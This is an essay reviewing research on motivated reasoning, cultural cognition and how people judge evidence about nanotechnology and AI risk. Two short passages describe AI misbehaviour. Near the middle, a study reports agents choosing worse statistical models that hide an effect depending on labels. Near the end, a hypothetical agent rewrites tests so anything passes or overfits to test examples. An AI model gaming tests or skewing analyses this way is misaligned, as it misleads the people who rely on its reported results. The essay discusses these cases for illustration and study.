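The reader should put the chance that she is corrupt at 67%, and the chance that the newspaper is biased at 67% too. A fan of hers who reads the same accusation, with a motive weight of 1/4 on her being corrupt, arrives at 33% for corruption and 83% for bias. He has no feelings about the newspaper, but he has come to distrust it because that was the easiest way to keep thinking well of her.

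In the same way, an engineer who hopes AI is safe could come to believe that Anthropic's researchers are doing marketing, without caring whether they are honest. But the fan has a Fully Bayesian Equivalent as well. A reader with no feelings about the politician who thought, before the accusation, that there was a 20% chance she was corrupt would also arrive at 33% and 83%.

### News that should change nobody's mind

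The economist Michael Thaler got round the problem by giving people news that tells an unmotivated person nothing. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked about a thousand Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. One question gave the American murder rate in 2008, when it was 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each question went through three steps:

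1. The subject guessed a number, choosing it so that she thought the true answer was equally likely to be higher or lower.
2. The computer told her that the answer was higher than her guess, or that it was lower. The message came from one of two sources, picked at random. "True News" was always right and "Fake News" was always wrong.
3. She said how likely it was that the message had come from True News.

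Suppose Fay guesses 50 and is told that the answer is higher. The rate is above 50 if the message came from True News and below 50 if it came from Fake News, and she thought each was 50% likely. The Bayes factor is therefore 50/50, or 1, so the message gives her no evidence about its source. The same would be true if she had guessed 20 or 90, because the computer compares the answer with her own guess, so her prior about crime can't explain her response.

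A Republican who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama might trust a message saying "higher" more than one saying "lower", and a Democrat might do the opposite. Subjects did rate messages favouring their own party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other party (standard error 0.6 points). The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new subjects and got the same result.

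On political topics, subjects trusted Fake News more than True News, because messages that contradicted their guesses in the welcome direction often came from Fake News. Half of the subjects could also revise their guesses, and they tended to move further from the average guess. The messages contained no information about the source, yet subjects' opinions grew more polarised after reading them.

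The design rules out several explanations besides different priors. Changing one's mind too little or clinging to earlier beliefs would not make "higher" more credible than "lower". Thaler also checked whether subjects had misreported their guesses or misunderstood what Fake News was, and concluded that neither was likely to explain the result.

Subjects may have exaggerated a little to support their side. Thaler paid them for accurate answers, but under his scoring rule a subject who thought the chance was 50% and answered 60% lost, on average, only one point out of 100. Political scientists have found that partisans' factual disagreements shrink when money depends on the answer. The penalty for exaggerating was similarly small for the revised guesses, so they don't settle whether subjects exaggerated.

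Thaler's test also can't detect every motive. It detects only wishes that change how people judge new information. If a Republican's wish had already raised her first guess and then had no further effect, that guess would still be in the middle of her motivated beliefs, and both messages would seem equally credible to her. She would pass the test even though her beliefs were motivated.

Most news doesn't come from a source with an even chance of being always right or always wrong, and tests closer to everyday conditions have given mixed results. Thaler lists three earlier studies in which people updated more from good news than from bad news, and five that didn't find this. In most of these studies, subjects updated too little from news of either kind, which makes a small effect of motive hard to detect.

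*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reversed the method to learn which kinds of question prompt motivated reasoning. It found that good news alone is not enough. This is some evidence against the simplest account of AI denial, in which people reject the danger just because it is unpleasant to think about. A threat to their politics or self-image may also be needed. But no question in a short online survey is as unpleasant as the death of one's children, so the result may not apply to AI risk.

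### Giving people a motive

The cleanest way to learn what a motive does is to randomly choose some people to receive it and others not to. The two groups then have the same prior beliefs on average, so a difference between them must come from the experimenter's treatment. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree on this approach, and argues that nobody had yet applied it cleanly to party politics.

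In 2002 Erica Dawson and colleagues did this with a well-known logic puzzle. Each of four cards stands for a person. One side shows whether the person has a certain trait, and the other shows whether the person died young. The rule to test is that everyone with the trait dies young. The visible sides read "has the trait", "lacks the trait", "died young" and "lived long".

Only the cards for the person with the trait and the person who lived long can refute the rule, because either could reveal someone with the trait who lived long. Most people turn over "died young" instead of "lived long", but that card can't refute the rule, which allows people without the trait to die young too. Only about 15% of participants chose the right cards when the rule was no threat, compared with about half of those who had been led to think it predicted their own early death. Participants also did better when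 testing an unflattering stereotype about a group they belonged to.

Different priors can't easily explain this, because the same cards could refute the rule however likely a person thinks it is. Greater effort might explain it, since someone who has just heard that she may die young has an excellent reason to get the answer right, which is an accuracy motive and not a directional one. Effort is a weaker explanation for the stereotype version, where the practical stakes are lower, although an insult can also make people think harder.

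The threatened participants were also the ones who reasoned correctly, because an unwelcome claim made them look for a counterexample, as everyone should have. So a sceptic who hates the idea of AI risk may be the first to find a real flaw in the argument for it, while someone attached to the argument may never look for one.

In 2024, Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto measured preferences and prior beliefs separately. People rated the methods of scientific studies, in some cases without knowing the results, which gave a baseline that Lord, Ross and Lepper didn't have. Ratings fell well below this baseline when people learned that the results went against their politics and beliefs. Prior beliefs affected the ratings, as they should, but preferences also had a separate effect.

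If a motive worked only as a fixed weight, as it does for Erik, people's reported priors would already include it, and preferences should have had no further effect. The extra effect suggests that people's wishes changed how they read the study itself. But researchers can measure a prior only roughly. Two people may both call a claim "likely" when one means 60% and the other 90%. If the second person is the one who wants the claim to be true, some of the effect of her prior will look like an effect of her preference.

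*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) reports the experiment that most directly separates motives from starting beliefs. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they want to believe, but also in what they have read for years, so the researchers gave people a new identity instead. Participants took a personality test, and the researchers told them, falsely, that their personality matched the character of a particular nation, which a computer had picked at random. Participants then judged whether various claims were true, some of them flattering to their new group and some not.

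In two experiments with 1,411 American adults, people applied a lower standard for accepting claims that suited their assigned group. They knew no more about that group than other participants did, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the result. The effect was small, but the motive was also weak, since it came from a brief, imaginary link with a foreign country. Ten years at an AI laboratory, or in a movement to stop one, might have a larger effect on what people accept.

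There may still be an explanation that doesn't involve motives. A woman who thinks she is honest and hears that she resembles the French has a little evidence that the French are honest. She might then believe a favorable story about them without wanting it to be true. In *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers still need to determine exactly what happens in people's minds when they reason this way.

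Researchers could use the same method to study AI. They could randomly give some participants a small bonus tied to an AI company's share price, have everyone read the same report on AI safety, and then ask how dangerous AI is. On average, the two groups would have the same starting beliefs and the same evidence about the danger. Nobody seems to have done this experiment.

### Telling people which side they are on

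Little has also tried to get around his own result. He and the economist Salvatore Nunnari relied on the fact that the order of evidence doesn't matter to an unmotivated person. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and multiplying by 3 and then by 4 gives the same answer as multiplying by 4 and then by 3. A motive can make the order matter. Someone who already knows that her party supports a proposal may ignore the arguments against it. If she reads the arguments first, she doesn't yet know which ones to ignore.

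In the first experiment by Little and Nunnari, the 1,500 participants read about six ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, such as a Colorado proposal to let voters rank candidates in order of preference. Each participant saw politicians from one party endorsing the proposition and politicians from the other opposing it, along with a reason for or against. Some saw the endorsement first and others saw the reason first. Endorsements had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason. But they had no more influence when they came first, and people remembered the reasons that suited their party no better than those that didn't. Following one's party may simply be a sensible shortcut for people who trust its judgement.

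In their second experiment, the researchers left out the parties and randomly told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those told to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those told to argue against. Among those who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12%. Both groups read the same facts, so the wider gap suggests that knowing their side in advance changed how people interpreted them.

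Memory could still cause an order effect without any motive, since people remember the beginning and end of a list best. Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always putting the side or the endorsement first or last. If memory alone explained the order effect, endorsements should have shown one too.

The researchers suspect that activists and politicians are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. If they are right, motivated reasoning about AI should be more common among people who debate it for a living, including company spokespeople, campaigners and professional sceptics, than among members of the public who dismiss the risk but have never had to defend a side.

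Another option is to watch how people reason, not just what they conclude, but people can't report most of their own thinking. A computer program that writes out its analysis is easier to watch. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents sets of invented data and changed only the labels. In one task, the agents had to decide from 20,000 medical records whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The label for the exposure was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or just "X". Whatever the label, its true effect was to roughly double the odds of cancer.

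The agents found harm most often when the label said alcohol and least often when it said vaccine, which matched what they had judged likely beforehand. An honest analyst with the same prior beliefs might do that too. But the label also led some agents to run more analyses or choose different statistical models, some of which hid the effect by adjusting for things that happened after the exposure. Yang calls this only suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, and the evidence was weaker in tasks about elections and wars. The caution is sensible, since the physicists also searched longer after their surprising neutrino result, but choosing a worse method because its answer is more believable is harder to defend.

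### How much difference could motives make?

The effects in most of these experiments are modest. If Thaler's 9-point difference means that the average subject put the two kinds of message at 54.5% and 45.5%, then subjects' wishes multiplied or divided the odds by a motive weight of about 1.2. Erik's motive was far stronger and divided the odds by 4. A weight of Thaler's size would have left Erik at about 45% after the first warning, not 20%.

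People don't form an opinion about AI in one step, however. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving to AI alignment, argued in 2026 that modest biases compound. A person chooses how to frame the question, which evidence to read, how good it is and what to remember of it. Other people, whom he trusts partly because they agree with him, have made the same choices before him. Herd gave each stage a factor by which it multiplies the odds of the favoured belief. For a typical thinker the factors are:

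| Stage | Own bias | Bias picked up from others |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Together the biases multiply the odds by 9. Herd lowers this to 6.6 because they won't all work in the same direction. A belief that deserves 50% confidence then ends up at 86%. He estimates 58% for a very careful thinker and 97% for someone in an echo chamber.

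Herd says that these figures are very rough and that no study has measured the total. They also cover confirmation bias in general, so the 86% figure doesn't estimate the effect of motives alone. Herd thinks motives cause a good part of that bias, but different priors and a preference for coherent stories contribute too.

Over half of the compounding comes from the two factors for selecting evidence. On their own, the other six multiply to 2.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 70%. The 1.9 comes from a meta-analysis in which people had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing material that agreed with them. But that figure measures what people choose to read, and doesn't show how far the reading changes their beliefs.

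Suppose a fair reader would read 10 articles for a claim and 10 against it, all equally strong, and a biased reader reads 19 for and 10 against. If each of the nine extra articles has a Bayes factor of 1.05, together they multiply the biased reader's odds by 1.05 to the ninth power, or about 1.6, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 61%. If each has a factor of 1.5, they multiply the odds by about 38, which raises it to 97%. Herd's 1.9 would be right if each article had a factor of about 1.07, but there is no particular reason to think so, which makes the figure a guess.

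The true figure could also be much lower than any of these. Nineteen articles that repeat one argument provide about as much evidence as one. Readers who know they mostly pick articles that support their view can discount them, although Little and Nunnari cite evidence that people seldom do this well.

A small motive could also have a large effect in a single step. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) studies people who face more than one explanation of the same information. Suppose Gus puts the risk from AI at 20%, and then a researcher at an AI company issues a warning. Gus should move to 50% if the researcher is sincere and stay at 20% if the warning is marketing. If he finds the two explanations about equally likely and reasons ideally, he will average them and say 35%. If a wish to feel safe then lowered his confidence in the researcher's sincerity from 51% to 49%, his answer would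 fall by less than one point. But some people pick the more likely explanation and ignore the other, so the same change in confidence would move their answer from 50% to 20%.

Being clever doesn't seem to make people more biased. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with what an unbiased person would have concluded. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the unbiased conclusion.

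In the Forecasting Research Institute's project about AI, the sceptics finished at a median of 0.12% and the worried participants at 20%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 208. If a motive of the size Thaler measured had pushed the two groups in opposite directions, it would account for a factor of 1.4. Herd's figure for a typical thinker, applied the same way, would account for a factor of about 44, leaving a nearly fivefold difference. Only his figure for people in echo chambers is large enough to produce the whole gap, and it is unlikely to apply to people who spent eight weeks debating the other side.

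## Experiments on how people judge new technologies

By the time psychologists began to study attitudes to AI, nearly everyone had heard of it, so it is hard to tell whether people's arguments led to their opinions or the other way round. Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, gave researchers a better chance to watch opinions form, because in 2006 most Americans knew almost nothing about it.

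Some officials still judged nanotechnology quickly. In December 2006, Berkeley, California, became the first American government to regulate it. The city's inquiry had begun with the question "What the heck is a nanoparticle?", and its environmental advisers admitted that scientists were only starting to understand the health effects. The rules may have been sensible caution, since they mainly required laboratories and factories to report how they would handle the particles safely.

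### Instant opinions about nanotechnology

In the same month, Dan Kahan and others at Yale's Cultural Cognition Project ran an online experiment with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reported in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that 81% of this group had previously heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% took a position, with 53% thinking the benefits would outweigh the risks and 36% thinking the opposite.

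Many people probably formed these opinions only seconds before giving them. In an earlier poll by Hart Research Associates, 47% of people were unsure about nanotechnology, against 11% in the Yale experiment. Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to having described nanotechnology before asking about it. People who laugh at AI risk when they first hear of it may likewise be making up an opinion because someone seems to expect one. If so, they should give it up more easily than people who laugh to protect themselves.

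Participants also rated how nanotechnology made them feel, from "very bad" to "very good". Their feelings predicted their judgement of its risks better than race, sex, education, politics or prior knowledge did. Adding feelings to the analysis raised the share of the variation in risk judgements that it explained from 18% to 29%. Kahan and colleagues concluded that emotion drives these judgements. But anyone who has just decided that a technology is dangerous will probably say it makes them feel bad, so the judgement may have come before the feeling.

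People who worried about global warming and nuclear power also felt more negative about nanotechnology. They may have transferred an old dislike to it, or reasonably expected it to resemble earlier industrial technologies.

### The same information, different conclusions

The Yale researchers were testing the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people judge risks in ways that fit their values about hierarchy, equality, individual freedom and community. They used a 12-item questionnaire to place people between hierarchy, with fixed ranks and roles, and equality. They used an 18-item questionnaire to place them between individualism and communitarianism, the view that society should provide for its members and may put its needs above theirs. They then split participants at the median of each scale.

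The theory predicts that individualists and hierarchs will doubt environmental dangers, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business and challenge the people in charge. It also predicts that egalitarians and communitarians, who tend to see business as a source of inequality or selfishness, will believe in the dangers more readily.

To test this, the researchers gave the remaining 350 or so participants two more paragraphs. One listed benefits such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease. The other stated that research was inconclusive, but that some of the materials might harm people who inhaled them and invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the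 risks).

| Group | Description only | Description and balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| White participants | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black participants | 2.32 | 2.02 |

The information had no effect on the overall average because it had opposite effects on different people. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the information, by 0.08 points, but 0.24 points less favourable with it. Republicans and Democrats also moved apart, but by so little that it could easily have been chance (p = 0.11).

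The shift of about a third of a point between the two value groups is modest, and both groups still leaned slightly toward the benefits. The evidence is weaker than the researchers' confident conclusions suggest. Only about 175 people on each side of each scale read the extra paragraphs, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm a prediction. Even so, the separate gap between hierarchs and egalitarians was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The gap between white and black participants widened more than the gap between the value groups.

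The result also doesn't require motivated reasoning. Suppose Hana and Ivan both think there is a 50% chance that nanotechnology will do more harm than good. Hana remembers asbestos, so the warning about breathing in particles doubles her odds, and she ignores the list of benefits because companies always promise benefits. Ivan remembers scares that came to nothing, so he ignores the warning, while the benefits halve his odds. Hana ends up at 67% and Ivan at 33%. They began with the same opinion of nanotechnology but different beliefs about warnings and promises, and those beliefs affected their opinions only once they read the information. If people's values correlate with such beliefs, as they probably do, balanced information will divide people with different values.

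The experiment is better evidence against the hope that people will come to like a technology as they learn about it. That hope rested on polls. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports that 81% of people already familiar with nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private guns, the internet and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Individualists, men and educated people were also more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. However, the experiment gave people only two paragraphs to read, and months of study might have had a different effect.

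### Who makes the argument

In the summer of 2007 the Yale researchers tested whether it matters who makes an argument. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes the experiment, which had about 1,600 participants. Half of them took part in a version without named speakers. Some people in this half read two arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology development until scientists knew more about its risks and one for continuing while the research went on. The rest of this half read no arguments.

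This part of the experiment only partly replicated the earlier result. Communitarians who read the arguments were more worried than those who didn't (3.76 against 3.63 on a six-point scale), and individualists who read them were less worried (3.57 against 3.66). But reading the arguments hardly widened the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.17 points whether or not they had read them, although balanced information had reversed the order of the two groups in the 2006 experiment.

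The other 800 participants read the same two arguments, attributed to invented policy experts at major universities. Each expert was presented with a photograph and a list of his books that indicated his values. The hierarchical individualist had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and the egalitarian communitarian had written *People Before Profit!* In separate tests, other people had judged that the experts held the intended values. The researchers randomly decided which expert made which argument.

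When an egalitarian expert argued for suspending nanotechnology development and a hierarchical expert argued for continuing it, egalitarian and hierarchical participants disagreed more than when the arguments were unattributed. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarians became more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchs. When both kinds of expert were equally likely to argue either side, the difference between the two groups practically disappeared, although individual participants still disagreed.

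The swap is strong evidence that people cared more about who was speaking than about how well the argument fitted their values. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that people may assume an expert who shares their values knows more than they could learn from two short arguments, or that they may adopt the expert's position to stay close to others like themselves. The second explanation would be identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's beliefs in line with those of a valued group.

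However, trust is enough to explain the swap. Participants knew nothing about nanotechnology and little about the experts, and whether to suspend development depends partly on values. An egalitarian could reasonably expect an egalitarian expert to care about the same harms she does, but she has less reason to think that writing a book about sexism makes him a better judge of whether particles damage the lungs. People can easily take this kind of trust too far, as they did in the experiment on sorting shapes.

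If AI is similar, a warning about extinction may persuade more people when it comes from someone who shares their values. But the experts in this experiment were fictional, and real experts have reputations and records that might influence people more than a list of book titles.

### What people think the technology is for

In April 2008 the researchers had 1,600 Americans each read one of four invented newspaper articles about nanotechnology. Each article emphasised a different use: consumer goods, government monitoring of factory pollution, commercial devices for cleaning the environment, or defence against chemical and biological weapons. All four included the same balanced paragraphs on risks and benefits.

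The researchers expected an article to reassure readers whose values it flattered and worry readers whose values it threatened, and the results partly supported this. They expected white men with hierarchical and individualist values to react most strongly. Among these men, 49% of those who read about consumer goods agreed that the risks of nanotechnology were likely to be large, compared with 62% of those who read about monitoring pollution. Fewer than 80 of these men read each article, so chance could explain the 13-point difference on that one question. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 60% and 59%. On a combined scale of three questions, the gap between the two groups differed by a statistically significant amount depending on which article they read.

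This experiment gives better evidence of a motive than the earlier ones. Random assignment gave the readers of each article the same starting beliefs on average, and all of them read the same facts about risks. But the articles also contained different information. An individualist who learns that officials will use nanotechnology to watch factories may count increased regulation among its risks, and he would then be applying his values consistently rather than distorting the evidence.

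In a similar experiment by the Yale group, individualists who read that nuclear power could help solve global warming were more likely to believe scientific information about warming than those who read that the solution was stricter pollution rules. Those who read about stricter rules were even less likely to believe in warming than individualists who had read no scientific information. This resembles the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay later found among Republicans, and distrust of the author could again explain part of the result. The Yale group later tried the approach with geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet.

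Other results of the nanotechnology experiment contradicted the theory. The theory predicted that the article on cleaning the environment for profit would please everyone, but it pleased nobody. The article on weapons made readers the most worried, although it presented nanotechnology as a defence. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that vivid dangers such as arsenic in drinking water and biological attacks frightened readers and made them more anxious about nanotechnology too. If they are right, an article about AI that protects hospitals from hackers could make readers more worried about AI, even if they admire the AI for catching the hackers.

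### How Germans read figures about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used questions with a correct answer, whereas the nanotechnology experiments asked for opinions. They preregistered two experiments on German adults, publishing their plans before collecting the data. In one, 1,692 people judged a system that issues residents' parking permits. In the other, 2,464 people judged self-driving cars and a program that predicts whether prisoners will commit new crimes after early release.

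Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to AI. They then read a small table of results from an invented study. One version of the parking table looked like this:

| Who processed the applications | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks had more satisfied customers than the AI, but they also handled more applications. The AI did better, satisfying 83% of its customers (202 out of 243) compared with 78% for the clerks (348 out of 446). Other participants saw the two rows of numbers swapped, so the clerks did better. A comparison group saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Attitudes to AI can't affect how someone compares two unnamed towns, so this group showed how well people read the table when they had no reason to prefer either answer.

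Attitudes to AI affected accuracy in all three cases. For parking permits, people whose attitude strongly matched the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the comparison group, and those whose attitude strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For predicting new crimes, an unwelcome answer made people less accurate, but a welcome one didn't make them significantly more accurate.

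Opinions on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had much less effect on accuracy than attitudes did. They made no clear difference for parking permits. They had a mild effect for self-driving cars, which Hemesath and Tepe treat with caution because these opinions were also slightly related to accuracy in the comparison group. For predicting crimes, people who got an answer that clashed with their opinion on regulation were up to 15 points less accurate. Part of the contrast may come from better measurement of attitudes, since those scales combined many questions. Opinions on regulation were measured with a single question because answers to the planned set weren't consistent with each other.

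Participants' prior beliefs could explain much of what Hemesath and Tepe interpret as motivated reasoning. The tables were hard to read. Participants chose between two answers and were right 52% of the time for parking permits, which is close to chance, 61% for predicting crimes and 66% for self-driving cars. Someone who can't work out a table has to guess, and it is sensible to guess the answer that seemed more likely beforehand.

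Suppose only one person in five can read the table, and the rest guess. With neutral labels, half the guessers are right, so 60% of the whole group are right. Suppose also that among people who distrust AI, three quarters of the guessers pick the human. Then 80% of that group are right if the human did better, and only 40% if the AI did. These invented figures differ from the neutral result by 20 points in each direction, about what Hemesath and Tepe found for parking permits, even though nobody in the example wants AI to fail.

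The attitude scales make it harder still to separate motives from beliefs, because they measure both feelings, such as finding AI sinister, and beliefs, such as that AI makes errors. Hemesath and Tepe accept that participants may have doubted the source of the data. They cite Little's work on this problem and suggest attributing the same table to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank. Paying people for correct answers would be another useful test, because it might lead those who can read the table to accept an unpleasant answer but wouldn't help those who can't read it.

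Whatever caused the errors, the experiments show that publishing sound test results may not settle an argument about AI, even when the results fit in a four-cell table. This applies whether the results favour AI or count against it. The main analysis combines people who like AI with people who dislike it, so it doesn't establish which group made more mistakes. The experiments also didn't ask about extinction, and nobody has test results that give a correct answer to that question.

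### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

Hemesath and Tepe adapted their tables from earlier research on reasoning about politics. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, is the best-known example. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, followed by a table of results. Some participants saw a table about whether a skin cream cured rashes, while others saw the same numbers in a table about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime.

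Most people read such a table by comparing the two numbers in the top row, or the two in the left column, when they should compare the ratios in the two rows. The researchers chose numbers that made both shortcuts give the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the table sometimes showed the cream or the ban working and sometimes showed it making things worse.

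As expected, numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, people were less accurate overall and tended to choose the answer that suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues found that this political gap was wider among the most numerate participants. They argue that an ordinary person's mistaken belief about gun laws has almost no effect on policy, but he can lose his friends' trust by disagreeing with them about it. Numerate people, in this account, face the same pressure and are better at finding reasons to agree with their friends.

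A person with no such motive might behave in the same way. Suppose a numerate supporter of gun control takes the shortcut and concludes that the ban increased crime. This surprises her, so she calculates the ratios and finds the right answer. If the shortcut had led her to conclude that the ban worked, she would have seen no reason to check. A less numerate supporter might be just as surprised but unable to find the mistake. Political differences would then be larger among numerate people, because only they can correct an answer they find implausible.

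The more serious problem is that other researchers have had trouble replicating the finding that numerate people are more divided. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. They found that values affected people's answers, but not that numerate people were more divided. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a larger study, also failed to reproduce the original result. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer objections to earlier replications. They used a large probability sample of Americans, chosen to represent the whole population, and again found no such link.

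Kahan's own team reported finding the pattern again in a large online sample, and according to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the science is "hardly settled". But the independent evidence now gives little support to the idea that able reasoners are generally more biased. The failed replications cast much less doubt on the claim that politics affects how people read evidence, which Connor and colleagues confirmed.

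*Bayesian or biased?* reports experiments that did not use difficult tables and in which analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased conclusion. In one, 501 Americans judged 16 political claims and then received a "true" or "false" signal for each, which they knew was correct two times in three. This accuracy gave the signal a Bayes factor of 2, so someone who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should have moved to 67% after seeing "true".

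Measuring beliefs also matters because people can criticise evidence and still learn from it. In a 1987 study, Kunda showed women research that linked heavy coffee drinking to a disease. Heavy coffee drinkers rated the research as less convincing than other people did, but they also substantially raised their estimate of their own risk. An engineer who complains about a report on AI risk may likewise come away more worried, and a researcher who recorded only the complaints would miss the change.

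So skill with numbers is no reason to suspect either a sceptic or someone who warns about AI of clever self-deception, but it doesn't guarantee fairness either. Hemesath and Tepe found that better-educated Germans read the tables about AI more accurately, but they found no substantial difference in bias between levels of education. Their samples were too small to detect a modest difference.

### Technologies that don't divide the parties

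According to Kahan and colleagues, very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide along group lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether radiation from mobile phones is dangerous. People have no group position to protect on such questions, and those who understand science best usually hold the views closest to the evidence.

Party loyalty can't explain much of the opposition to genetically modified food. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten Republicans and a similar share of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. Disgust, distrust of large companies or misunderstanding might explain more of the opposition. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that the most extreme opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest.

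Teaching people about the technology seems to help. In an experiment that Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues also published in 2019, participants who spent five weeks learning the science of genetic modification came to see the food as less risky and were more willing to eat it. Giving people two paragraphs on nanotechnology worked much less well. The difference may come from the longer teaching, or from scientists knowing a good deal about whether modified food is safe, while research on nanotechnology was inconclusive. A course on extinction risk from AI would face the same uncertainty, since its teachers would disagree about the risk.

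Even on subjects that divide the parties, people don't always misread the evidence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers gave 1,500 Republicans and Democrats the same figures on the health effects of vaccination, lockdowns, face masks and the drug hydroxychloroquine. They had predicted that each side would read the figures to suit its politics, but they found no evidence that either did. Participants with better numerical skills were no more partisan in how they read the figures. Two people can therefore agree about what a table shows and still disagree about vaccines, perhaps because they trust different doctors or have read different things.

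In Germany, Hemesath and Tepe likewise found no substantial difference between left and right in how strongly people's attitudes to AI affected how they read the tables. People's feelings and beliefs about AI mattered a great deal, but at the time of the experiments these had not become tied to their politics.

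## How controversy makes technical questions harder to settle

At the time of the German experiments, people's feelings about AI had little to do with party politics. That could change through politicisation, in which a position on a question becomes a sign of party or group membership. Politicisation can make even narrow technical questions hard to settle, such as how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on tests.

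Suppose researchers give an agent 1,000 programming tasks, each with an automatic test that checks whether the finished program works. In 8 runs the agent rewrites the test so that anything passes. In another 32 it writes a program that recognises the test's examples but fails on everything else. In another 60 it copies a solution from the internet, which the instructions neither allowed nor forbade. The agent cheats in 0.8%, 4% or 10% of runs, depending on which of these count as cheating. Researchers with nothing at stake could report all three figures and argue informally about the definitions.

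Then a legislator proposes to ban the sale of any agent that cheats in more than 5% of runs. Whether the product is legal now depends on how cheating is defined. The company that makes it insists that copying isn't cheating, while campaigners for the ban insist that it is. The question has become much harder to answer, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

### Answers that show which side someone is on

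Before the bill, an engineer who said that agents often cheat was only talking about agents. Afterwards she also seems to be taking a side, so her opinion is weaker evidence. Suppose that before the bill, 80% of experts would have said that agents often cheat if it were true, and 10% if it were false, a Bayes factor of 8. After the bill, half of the experts, split evenly between the two sides, say whatever helps their side, and the other half answer as before. Now the figures are 65% and 30%, and the Bayes factor falls to about 2.2. A listener who starts at 50% and hears one expert say that agents often cheat should now move to 68%, compared with 89% before the bill.

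Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied early American state laws on AI to find out what makes legislators divide by party. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on discrimination against protected groups by insurers' algorithms. Legislators argued about how much racial bias there was and whether AI caused it, which are at least partly factual questions, and then voted along party lines. A year later, some of the bill's most vocal opponents supported a bill on facial recognition, in which racial discrimination was one concern among several.

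Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators follow their party when a problem involves an issue the parties already fight about, such as racial justice. But lobbying may explain part of the difference. Ten insurance associations opposed the first bill or asked for major changes, and no academics testified on it. Six academics supported the second bill, and only two witnesses opposed it.

### Labels that combine several questions

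Critics call people who expect an AI catastrophe "doomers", while "accelerationists" want AI to develop as fast as possible. Each label combines answers to at least three questions: how fast AI will improve, whether people can control it, and what governments should do. Even if each question had only two answers, there would be eight combinations, and the two labels would cover only two of them. Neither label fits someone who expects AI to overtake people soon, trusts engineers to control it, and wants strict regulation to protect jobs.

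Many people hold mixed views like these. The sceptics and worried experts in the forecasting project nearly agreed about whether AI would outperform people, but disagreed greatly about extinction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries.

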